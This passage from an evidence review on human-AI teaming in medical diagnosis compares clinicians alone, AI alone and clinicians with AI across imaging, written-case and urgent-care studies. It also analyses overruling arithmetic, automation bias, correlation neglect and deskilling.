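Peng Liu and three colleagues reviewed 52 studies in clinical settings, according to the abstract in HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (2025), a post on a health information forum. According to the summary in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other. The medical evidence is therefore consistent with the general evidence,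 although the combination did best in some cases.

### Prostate scans

*AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images* (Twilt, Saha and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest three-way comparisons in imaging. In the study, 61 readers from 53 centres in 17 countries examined magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans of 360 men for clinically significant prostate cancer, which excludes the least aggressive tumours. Of these men, 122 had such a cancer.

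Each reader judged 60 of the scans twice, once with the AI and once without, four weeks apart. With the AI, they saw a map of suspicious areas and an overall score from 1 to 10 for the patient. The readers' AUC was 0.882 without the AI and 0.916 with it, but the AI alone reached 0.947. So the readers gained only about half of what they could have gained by adopting the AI's scores.

The readers did use the AI. They gave a different score with it in 33% of their readings, and in 17% the change switched the scan between negative and positive. At the usual threshold for a suspicious scan, their sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and their specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%. The researchers counted this as three more cancers found and 10 fewer false alarms.

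The less experienced readers gained the most. Their AUC rose by 0.053, compared with 0.018 for the experts, and with the AI they did better than experts working without it. This is a large benefit for a hospital with no prostate specialist, and it does not require removing the radiologist.

The AI's lead over the assisted readers is less certain than the readers' improvement with AI help. The researchers planned to formally test only the improvement, and the confidence intervals for the AI alone and the assisted readers overlap slightly. The lead is also in AUC rather than at a particular threshold. The test favored the AI, because the researchers had built the AI from the five best entries in an earlier competition and drew the 360 scans from the collection used for testing in that competition. The lead might be smaller or absent at a hospital with different scanners or patients.

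Even so, the result leads Twilt and colleagues to suggest partial automation for groups of patients where the AI is highly confident. Their study did not test this, and the AI's lead across all 360 scans may come mostly from the difficult ones.

### From GPT-4 as a tool to GPT-4 as a colleague

The best-known medical result comes from a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, in which physicians worked through written cases. The 50 participants were mostly specialists in internal medicine, according to *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*. Physicians with access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

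These figures include points for giving evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and for proposing sensible next steps, so they aren't the share of patients whom each group diagnosed correctly, though people often read them that way. A busy physician who reaches the right diagnosis without writing down all the evidence loses points, which gives an advantage to a language model that lists every relevant finding.

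GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the trial matters mainly for the work that followed it. In 2026 Everett, Bunning and colleagues, including Goh, published *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, which kept GPT-4, the cases and the scoring but changed how physicians worked with the AI. They instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case itself, compare its analysis with the physician's, point out where the two agreed and disagreed, and comment on every diagnosis. Some of the 70 physicians saw the AI's analysis before answering. The others answered first and could then revise their answers.

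| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The gap had almost disappeared. GPT-4 alone scored about as well as in the earlier trial, so a better model does not explain the improvement. Everett and colleagues credit the new way of working, which is plausible, but physicians had also had more time to get used to chatbots, and they were not randomly assigned to the old or new design.

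The remaining difference between the AI and the assisted physicians was not statistically significant, but the researchers had planned the trial to detect differences of about 10 points between the two ways of working, so it could easily have missed a real gap of two or three. If the two were equally accurate, premise 2 would be false for this task, but adding the physicians, who spent more than 10 minutes on each case, would still not have improved accuracy.

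The trial also exposed a weakness in using an AI for a second opinion. In a sample of cases where the physician had answered first, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI went first, the figure was 3%. The physician's answer had probably influenced the AI's output, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a correct diagnosis than it would be if the AI had worked independently.

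Other research on language models is similarly mixed. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pooled the available studies. In those that tested clinicians alone, AI alone, and clinicians with AI, clinicians with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone. The paper describes the evidence as preliminary and highly uncertain.

### Helping clinicians is not the same as matching the AI

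Clinicians have done better with AI than without it on many kinds of task. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had the right diagnosis in their top three in 65% of consultations without AI and 75% with it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 140 studies, found that most of them reported benefits, though few measured what happened to patients.

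Some researchers count how many mistakes clinicians correct after seeing the AI's output and how many correct answers they abandon. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians made 1,300 assessments of images from inside the ear. After seeing the AI's output, they corrected 384 mistakes and abandoned 46 correct diagnoses. In 33 of those 46 cases, the AI had agreed with the clinician's original diagnosis, so wrong advice from the AI cannot have caused most of the losses.

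A ratio of eight corrections to one loss shows that clinicians did better with the AI than without it. It doesn't show that they should stay involved, because a clinician who started with 400 mistakes and copied the AI every time would also have an excellent ratio. To judge whether clinicians add anything to the AI, researchers would have to count how many of the AI's mistakes clinicians corrected and how many of its correct answers they overruled.

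Physicians using RareLens, an AI system for rare diseases, can be more accurate than physicians alone but much less accurate than the system alone. RareLens combines the reasoning of several language models to flag a possible rare disease, diagnose it, propose treatment and predict the outcome. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RareLens*, tested it with 23 physicians from 10 hospitals on 1,287 past cases, of which 371 were rare diseases. When physicians saw its output at the flagging stage, they corrected 49.8% of their mistakes and changed only 7.3% of their correct answers to wrong ones. In the rare cases, physicians with its help were right at every stage, from flagging to prognosis, 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.8% for physicians alone and 21.3% for RareLens alone.

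This is among the largest reported gaps between an AI and the clinicians it assists, but the criterion is very strict because it requires being right at every stage. A physician who recognised the disease and chose the right treatment would still fail if they misjudged how the patient would do afterwards. The flagging stage is closer to how hospitals detect disease in practice. Chen and colleagues report the sensitivity of each arrangement and the range of overall accuracies, from 76.4% to 82.9%, which together limit how many false alarms there could have been.

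| | Rare diseases flagged (of 371) | False alarms (of 916) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | about 137 | at most about 70 |
| Physicians with RareLens | about 211 | about the same as without it |
| RareLens alone | about 291 | at least about 140 |

RareLens flagged about 80 more rare diseases than the physicians it assisted, but it also raised at least twice as many false alarms. In this test, 29% of patients had a rare disease, whereas Chen and colleagues put the share in the general population at 3.5% to 5.9%. Among 10,000 patients of whom 500 had a rare disease, the same error rates would give RareLens about 107 more correct flags than the assisted physicians and at least 730 more false alarms, or around seven for each extra patient found. Many patients with rare diseases wait years for a diagnosis, so finding more of them may well justify the extra false alarms, but RareLens is not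 as clearly superior as the end-to-end figures suggest. With its help, the physicians found many more rare diseases than they did alone, with about the same number of false alarms.

Physicians may have gained less from RareLens because they read the whole case and committed to an answer before seeing its conclusion. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other arrangements might work better, such as having the AI gather and organise information before the physician forms a view. The review of 52 clinical studies supports this. Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in overall score between physicians who saw the AI's analysis before forming their own view and those who saw it after, but those who saw it first scored 8.9% better on final diagnoses and next steps.

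### Did the physicians read the advice?

The 2026 case for AI alone also draws on *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, 2025), a study of 461 real visits to a virtual urgent care clinic. The AI questioned patients by chat before a video visit, then offered the physician a diagnosis and a plan. Its recommendations were optimal more often than the physicians' decisions. At first sight, physicians with AI seem to have done worse than AI alone.

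But the physicians had to scroll down to see the AI's recommendations, and the researchers do not know how often they did. The physicians' results therefore mix assisted and unassisted decisions in unknown proportions. Zeltzer told Medical Economics (2025) that the study measured only the accuracy of the recommendations, not their effect on physicians. The study cannot show that physicians made the AI's advice worse, because they may never have seen it.

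It does offer some evidence that the AI gave better advice than the clinic's physicians, but there are several reasons for caution. In 133 of the 639 visits with complete records, the AI made no full recommendation because its confidence about whether the patient needed an emergency department was too low. The physicians had to deal with those patients as well. The physician Arman Shahriar also objects, in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, that the experts who scored the recommendations knew which came from the AI. Employees of K Health, which developed the AI and paid for the study, took part in the scoring. The experts also often disagreed widely with one another, even though the cases were fairly simple.

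The most useful finding for premise 2 comes from the visits where the AI and the physician did not do equally well. The experts preferred the AI's recommendation in 20.8% of all visits and the physician's in 11.3%. The AI's advice was optimal in 77.1% of visits, the physicians' in 67.1%, and both in 58.3%, so at least one was optimal in about 85.9%. Somebody who always knew which to follow would therefore have given optimal advice in almost nine percentage points more visits than the AI did.

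Nobody could choose perfectly, but the physicians' better decisions partly reflected skill. Zeltzer and colleagues found that physicians were better at adjusting when new information came up during the consultation, while the AI was better at spotting warning signs and following guidelines. The AI made its recommendations before the video visit, so it could not respond to what the patient said there. An AI that listened to the visit might adjust better, and a physician who actually read the AI's list of warning signs might miss fewer of them.

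### When the combination beats both

The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only medical professionals or only AI models, because people and AI made systematically different mistakes. Adding a single AI model to a group of people improved the group's diagnoses. Adding a person to a group of AI models also improved them, so human input does not always make AI less accurate.

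The way the judgements were combined probably made the difference. In these groups, people and models diagnosed the cases separately and a rule then combined their answers, so no physician could overrule the AI after seeing its answer. That is closer to double reading than to assisted reading. The NHS simulation in which an AI replaced the second human reader was similar.

The accuracy figures don't account for the time such groups would need. Several physicians diagnosing every patient would take far more time than one physician with an AI, and many hospitals hope to save time. Like the trials with GPT-4, the research used written cases, not real patients.

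A clinician working with an AI can also beat the AI alone simply because the AI is not very good. *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, a randomised trial, had physicians interpret electromyography, a test of electrical activity in the muscles. Their reports scored 0.94 out of 1 on average both with and without an AI's help. The AI's own reports scored 0.70, so replacing the physicians with it would have made the reports much worse.

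It is less clear whether clinicians can learn to improve on an AI that outperforms them. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis of 106 experiments. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in one session, had no practice and never found out whether they had been right. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave any participants the correct answers.

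When participants were given the correct answers as feedback, the human and AI together did slightly better on average than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12). Without feedback, they did worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, but the difference between them was larger in studies where the AI also explained its output, with a g of 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. This may be because explanations help only people who have had the chance to learn when the AI's explanations are wrong.

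The reanalysis compares different studies, none of which randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so it does not establish that practice would turn the loss into a gain. But it weakens the claim that the loss is inevitable, because most of the evidence for the loss comes from people who had almost no chance to learn how to use the AI.

Feedback is also harder to provide in medicine than in an experiment. A doctor reading a CT scan for a fracture may learn the same day whether the reading was right, but a radiologist who dismisses an AI's warning on a mammogram may not learn for years, if ever, that the woman had cancer. Hospitals could instead train clinicians on old cases with known outcomes. The readers in the prostate study practised on only six examples before they began.

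### What the reader studies leave out

Most of the studies that compare all three arrangements take place outside normal care. The radiologists who read the prostate scans used an online workstation, and no man had a biopsy because of their decisions. A radiologist with a real patient may be more careful, or may be more reluctant to clear a scan for fear of missing a cancer. Clinicians at work also face interruptions and fatigue, which don't affect software. The studies could therefore be biased for or against clinicians.

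Like the emergency study of o1, these studies also tend to leave out information that only the clinician would have. The prostate readers knew each man's age and blood test results, but they could not speak to him or consult the referring colleague. Physicians in the written-case trials could not ask follow-up questions. The urgent care visits are the main exception, and they are also where physicians had the advantage in responding to new information.

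Average accuracy does not measure how serious the mistakes are. Suppose an AI alone makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases, five of them fatal, and a clinician working with it makes 60 mistakes, one of them fatal. The AI alone is more accurate, but most patients would choose to have the clinician involved. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly note that including people in radiology may be worthwhile if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

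Clinicians could just as easily be the source of the worst mistakes. Most of these studies are too small to show which is true, because very serious errors are rare. Zeltzer and colleagues did grade severity, and their experts judged the AI's advice potentially harmful in 2.8% of visits (about 13) and the physicians' decisions in 4.6% (about 21). With so few visits, the difference could be due to chance.

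## Why clinicians can make an accurate AI less accurate

A clinician with the final say over an AI's verdicts changes their accuracy only by overruling the AI. Overruling it sometimes corrects a mistake and sometimes replaces a correct verdict with a wrong one, so the effect on patients depends on how often each happens.

### The arithmetic of overruling

Suppose an AI gives yes-or-no verdicts and is right with probability a. A clinician wrongly overrules a share w of its correct verdicts and corrects a share c of its mistakes. The probability that the final decision is right is then

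a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

The first term is the correct verdicts that the clinician leaves alone, and the second is the mistakes that the clinician puts right. The total is higher than a only if

c/w > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is correct, which are 4 to 1 for an AI that is 80% accurate, 9 to 1 at 90% and 99 to 1 at 99%. A clinician who corrects 30% of the AI's mistakes and wrongly overrules 5% of its correct verdicts has a ratio of 6, and would therefore make the 80% accurate AI more accurate but the other two less accurate.

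| Accuracy of AI alone | Mistakes corrected per 1,000 cases | Correct verdicts spoiled per 1,000 cases | Accuracy with the clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60 | 40 | 82% |
| 90% | 30 | 45 | 88.5% |
| 99% | 3 | about 50 | about 94% |

The clinician is equally skilled in all three rows but stops helping once the AI is more than about 86% accurate.

In practice, w and c would probably change as the AI improved. Its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot, which would lower c, but clinicians might learn to overrule it less often. If the clinician in the table wrongly overruled only 1% of correct verdicts, accuracy with the 90% accurate AI would rise to 92.1%.

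### When a missed disease is worse than a false alarm

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are ill, and an AI misses 40 of them and raises 60 false alarms, which makes it 90% accurate. Two clinicians each correct 30 of its mistakes and overturn 45 of its correct verdicts. One tends to suspect disease and the other to dismiss it.

| | Missed disease | False alarms | Accuracy |
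|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 40 | 60 | 90% |
| With the suspicious clinician | 25 | 90 | 88.5% |
| With the dismissive clinician | 55 | 60 | 88.5% |

The suspicious clinician finds 15 more ill patients than the AI alone but raises 30 more false alarms. If missing a disease is more than twice as bad as a false alarm, patients are better off with this clinician, even though accuracy falls. The dismissive clinician makes things worse however the two errors are weighted. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) inferred from radiologists' recommendations that the radiologists typically treated a missed finding as about twice as bad as a false alarm. By that standard, the suspicious clinician and the AI alone would be equally good.

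However, a hospital can also lower the AI's threshold for flagging a patient, so that it misses fewer ill patients but raises more false alarms. This takes no clinician time. The suspicious clinician helps only if the AI would still miss more than 25 ill patients when set to raise 90 false alarms.

### Rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice

Algorithm aversion means rejecting an AI's output even though it is more accurate than one's own judgement, and it raises w. The psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, who named it in 2015, found in experiments that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even if they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Clinicians who use an AI every day will eventually see it make an obvious mistake, so they may be especially prone to algorithm aversion.

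People can also underuse an AI without disliking it. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the AI's answers only about 28% of the weight they deserved. GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models, would have done better alone. The study did not involve clinicians or medical questions.

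Automation bias is the opposite fault, accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, and it lowers c. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer, after showing them a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

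The results give both c, the share of mammograms with a wrong AI suggestion that radiologists still graded correctly, and w, the share with a correct suggestion that they graded wrongly. Together, c and w determine how accurate an AI can be before these radiologists make it less accurate.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | AI accuracy above which they do harm |
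|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 49% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 72% |

More experienced radiologists were much better at rejecting wrong suggestions, but hardly any better at accepting correct ones. If the same rates held in practice, even the very experienced radiologists would lower the accuracy of any AI that was right more than 72% of the time.

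The study's figures probably wouldn't hold exactly in practice. BI-RADS has several grades, so a radiologist who chose a neighbouring grade was counted as wrong, even though the woman's care might have been the same. Radiologists also have more reason to overrule an AI that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases than a more accurate one. And the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to grade, in which case the suggestions caused only part of the fall in accuracy.

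A smaller study avoids that last problem because its nine readers judged the same brain scans with and without an AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, the AI sometimes marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery that can burst. On those scans, inexperienced readers reported no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

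Automation bias is a reason to doubt that clinicians protect patients from an AI's mistakes, but it cannot by itself make the pair less accurate than the AI alone. If a clinician accepted every verdict, w and c would both be zero, and the pair would be exactly as accurate as the AI. The pair can only be less accurate if the clinician overrules correct verdicts. The radiologists in the mammography experiment followed most of the AI's wrong suggestions and also departed from about a fifth of the right ones.

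Radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand warn in their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that clinicians may accept an AI's mistakes or reject its correct findings. Fixing one problem can make the other worse. If a hospital tells clinicians to be more sceptical of its AI, they will probably catch more of its mistakes but also reject more of its correct findings.

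### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues give the most detailed account of how clinicians go wrong. They had 227 professional radiologists estimate the probability of each possible abnormality in chest X-rays from 324 past patients of Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with an AI's estimates, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' estimates with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

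The AI alone had an AUC of 0.85, higher than that of 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its output, they moved their estimates about 18% closer to it, but their average accuracy did not improve. They became more accurate when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and less accurate when it was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out.

To explain this, the researchers compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines evidence correctly. Such a reader starts from the odds of disease based on their own reading (a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9). They then multiply those odds by a factor for how strongly the AI's output points to disease, beyond what they already know. The researchers let each part count for more or less than it should:

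log(final odds) = b × log(AI's factor) + d × log(own odds)

The ideal reader gives full weight to both the AI's evidence (b = 1) and their own (d = 1). The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight (b = 0.26) and their own nearly full weight (d = 0.88).

Suppose a radiologist puts the probability of disease at 10%, and the AI's output is 20 times as likely if the patient is ill as if the patient is healthy. An ideal reader would combine the two into a probability of 69%, but a reader who weighted them as the radiologists did would arrive at 24%. Only 16% of participants said they thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust doesn't explain most of this gap.

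AI can make radiologists less accurate because they treat its output as independent of their own reading, although both come from the same X-ray. Economists call this error correlation neglect. Radiologists also give the AI too little weight, but that alone would not make them less accurate than they were without it. Their assessments would still move in the right direction, just not far enough.

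Suppose 15% of patients have some abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 60%, while the AI's output is 40%. The radiologist should probably become less suspicious, because the AI's score already reflects the same shadow and is lower than the radiologist's estimate. If the AI had used separate evidence, its score would be a reason for more suspicion, because 40% is well above 15%. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, the radiologists raised their estimates on average, while the ideal reader would have lowered them.

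Agarwal and colleagues grouped the radiologists' assessments by how a radiologist who ignored the overlap would respond to the AI's output. The last column shows how much farther the real radiologists' estimates then moved from the experts' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1. A negative number means they moved closer.

| Reader who ignores the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in error with the AI |
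|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

A quarter of the assessments improved a lot and the rest got slightly worse. The average therefore understates how much the AI could have helped if radiologists had known when to ignore it.

The researchers then worked out who should handle each X-ray, given the AI's output and the cost of a radiologist's time. They found that it was usually best to have either the AI alone or a radiologist who had not seen the AI's output decide. For one common abnormality, radiologists would take part in only 51% of cases even when a missed finding was extremely harmful, and in most of those they would work without the AI. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist with the AI.

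These results may not apply to every hospital. The experts' opinion is not proof of disease, the AI dates from 2019, and no patient's care depended on the answers. The AI's effect also varied between radiologists, 48% of whom became more accurate with it. But carelessness is an unlikely explanation for the results, because the participants did about as well as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays, and paying some participants for accuracy made no significant difference.

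### When each arrangement is best

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model of correlation neglect to work out whether the clinician alone, the AI alone or the clinician with the AI should do best. Each estimates an unknown quantity, such as how advanced a disease is. The clinician and the AI each see some of the available clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the clinician already has.

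The model measures the strength of evidence by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the estimate it gives. Let p be the precision of what everyone knows before examining the patient, h that of the clinician's clues and m that of the AI's. The expected squared errors are then:

- Clinician alone: 1/(p + h)
- AI alone: 1/(p + m)
- Clinician who uses the AI but ignores the overlap: 1/T + 2λm/T², where T = p + h + m

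Without overlap, the last term disappears and the clinician with the AI always does best. The penalty grows as the overlap grows. If p and h are both 1, the best arrangement depends on how strong the AI's evidence is compared with the clinician's.

| Overlap | Clinician alone is best | Clinician with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Never | m below about 1.55 | m above about 1.55 |
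| 67% | m below 0.68 | m from 0.68 to about 1.10 | m above about 1.10 |
| 85% | m below 1 | Never | m above 1 |

When the clinician already has less than half of the AI's evidence, even a weak AI helps. With more overlap, a weak AI makes the clinician less accurate, because it mostly repeats what the clinician has already taken into account. With very high overlap, the stronger of the two should decide alone. A radiologist and an AI that look at the same single image probably have nearly this much overlap.

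An ideal reader who allows for the overlap does at least as well with an AI as without it, and at least as well as the AI alone. So in this model, AI alone does best only because people misuse its output. Amin and colleagues conclude that if AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it, AI alone will eventually be the best choice.

Two things weaken that conclusion. First, the AI in the model can only gather clues it has access to, so if much of the relevant evidence is at the bedside, it may run out of clues before it reaches the point where it should decide alone. Second, nobody knows how large the overlap is in most medical tasks, a question Amin and colleagues leave for future research.

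The model also assumes that clinicians give the AI's evidence full weight, but in the chest X-ray experiment they did not. Kong and colleagues, including Amin, extended the model to yes-or-no decisions, let clinicians' trust in the AI vary, and found that giving an AI too little weight can partly compensate for counting shared evidence twice. Persuading clinicians to trust the AI more could therefore make them less accurate if they still double-counted that evidence. When the AI and clinicians share much of their evidence, switching to a more accurate AI could also make clinicians less accurate, since they would have more evidence to double-count.

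### What only the clinician knows

Clinicians can add the most when they know something the AI does not. In the chest X-ray experiment, the AI had only the image. Access to the clinical history reduced the radiologists' error by 4.0%, while access to the AI made no significant difference. A cloudy area on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely, and without one the radiologist has more reason to suspect cancer.

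Independent evidence is especially valuable for rare diseases. Amin and colleagues consider a disease that affects one person in 1,000, where the clinician and the AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them examines a patient and flags the disease, the probability that the patient has it is 6.5%. If both flag it on the basis of separate evidence, the probability is 83.1%. Their agreement would be much weaker evidence of disease if both had relied on the same misleading shadow in an image.

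The same reasoning applies to what a doctor learns by examining and talking to a patient. The doctor may notice that the patient is confused, that pressing on the abdomen hurts, or that the patient's account of the symptoms has changed since the morning. These are good reasons to overrule an AI that has seen only a scan, and decisions to overrule it on these grounds are the most likely to be right because the doctor has information the AI lacks.

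Still, a clinician with private information doesn't have to make the decision. A doctor could record the cough and let an AI weigh it with the X-ray, much as psychiatric raters supplied the observations for the 1941 schizophrenia formula. Agarwal and colleagues say that the data used to train image-reading AI lacks clinical histories because of practical obstacles and privacy law. Language models can already read a patient's notes, so AI may soon have some of the information that only clinicians have today. What clinicians notice but never write down will take longer to reach an AI.

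### What chess shows

People on both sides of this debate cite chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of the game in which people play with a computer's help. In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online tournament of this kind against teams that included grandmasters, who also had computers. For years this was a favourite example of people and machines doing better together. But chess programs kept improving, and a player who overrules one of the best programs today is far more likely to make the move worse than better.

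Chess therefore shows that a person can improve on the software's results at first and then stop adding anything as the software gets better, as the override formula implies. It doesn't show that this has happened in medicine. The best chess programs are far stronger than any human player, whereas AI is usually only modestly better than clinicians at detecting disease, and in some tasks it isn't better at all.

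In chess, the player and the program also see the same board, so neither has private information. The rules of chess are fixed, while a new scanner can upset an AI's operating point. A game has an undisputed result within hours, so everyone can see which player is stronger. Reading a single scan with no other information about the patient is the medical task most like chess, and diagnosing a patient in an emergency department is much less like it.

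### Deskilling

Using an AI may also erode the clinician's own skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting growths in late 2021. Afterwards, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

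In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced at their clinics and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, however, and the centres' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many procedures as before. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. If the AI helps at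 all, this suggests that the patients or working conditions changed, in addition to any loss of skill.

Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, before (0.062 per colonoscopy) and after (0.063). Doctors with decades of practice are also unlikely to have lost their skill in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the problem is attention, which might recover faster than skill.

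A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such effect. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
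|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' results are hard to reconcile with a loss as large as the Polish estimate, though a smaller loss is possible. The Norwegian study wasn't randomised either, and it counted growths of a certain size instead of confirmed adenomas. Deskilling is a plausible risk, but researchers have not yet established it.

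If it does occur, it supports both sides of the argument. It would make the clinician a worse check on the AI. The clinician who raises an AI's accuracy from 80% to 82% does so by correcting 30% of its mistakes. If that share fell to 15%, and the clinician still overruled as many of the AI's correct answers, their combined accuracy would be 79%, lower than the AI's alone. A hospital that keeps clinicians in the decision for safety might find after some years that they no longer make it safer.

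But deskilling also makes the clinician a worse fallback. Someone has to take over when a network fails, a new scanner disrupts the software or a patient falls outside the group for which the AI works. Hospitals also need skilled readers to notice when an AI has started to lose accuracy. Removing clinicians from the task would presumably erode their skills faster than assisting them does, and new doctors might never acquire those skills. A hospital that chose AI alone would therefore have to pay some people to keep practising a task that it no longer needed them to do every day.

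### Changing how clinicians and AI work together

Defenders of assisted reading can reply that these results show only that this is a poor way to combine clinicians with AI. In most studies, a clinician sees the AI's output and decides informally how much weight to give it. Other arrangements might keep what the clinician adds and avoid most of the loss in accuracy.

Clinicians could record their own judgement before they see the AI's. This preserves an independent second opinion, but it does not teach them to combine the two correctly. In part of the chest X-ray experiment, 35 radiologists read every case without the AI first, and Agarwal and colleagues used their answers when estimating the biases. The written-case trial by Everett and colleagues also did not support having the physician go first.

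Independent readings are more promising if a fixed rule combines them. On the chest X-rays, the ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's had an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The gain is modest given the radiologist's time it requires, but it shows that the radiologists' readings added useful information. A rule could also give less weight to agreement based on shared evidence, which people find hard to do. Agarwal and colleagues caution that clinicians might change what they report once they know that a rule will determine the final decision.

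Another option is to send each case to either the AI or the clinician, whichever is likely to handle it better, as some breast screening programmes have begun to do with clearly normal mammograms. This avoids the problem of combining evidence because only one of them decides. It relies on the AI being less confident in the cases it is more likely to get wrong.

Developers could also build AI that complements clinicians better. Amin and colleagues suggest training it to predict what clinicians miss, which would reduce the overlap. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) proved that when people hand over whole cases without reviewing the result, the AI with the best accuracy across all cases is not always the best partner. An AI that is more accurate on the cases people hand over can be better, even if it is less accurate on the cases they keep.

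The most common proposal is to train clinicians, but support for it is mixed so far. In an article by the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch recommends showing users how probable each output is, teaching them how the system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment saw probabilities, watched a video about the AI, studied 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test, but still misjudged how to use it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had been trained in AI literacy.

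None of this training showed clinicians how often their own decisions to overrule the AI were right. Agarwal and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis in which radiologists who had a better idea of how accurate they were gained more from the AI. Hospitals could give each clinician this feedback by recording the AI's result, the clinician's decision and the eventual diagnosis, and then calculating w and c.

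## Letting AI close the clearly normal mammograms

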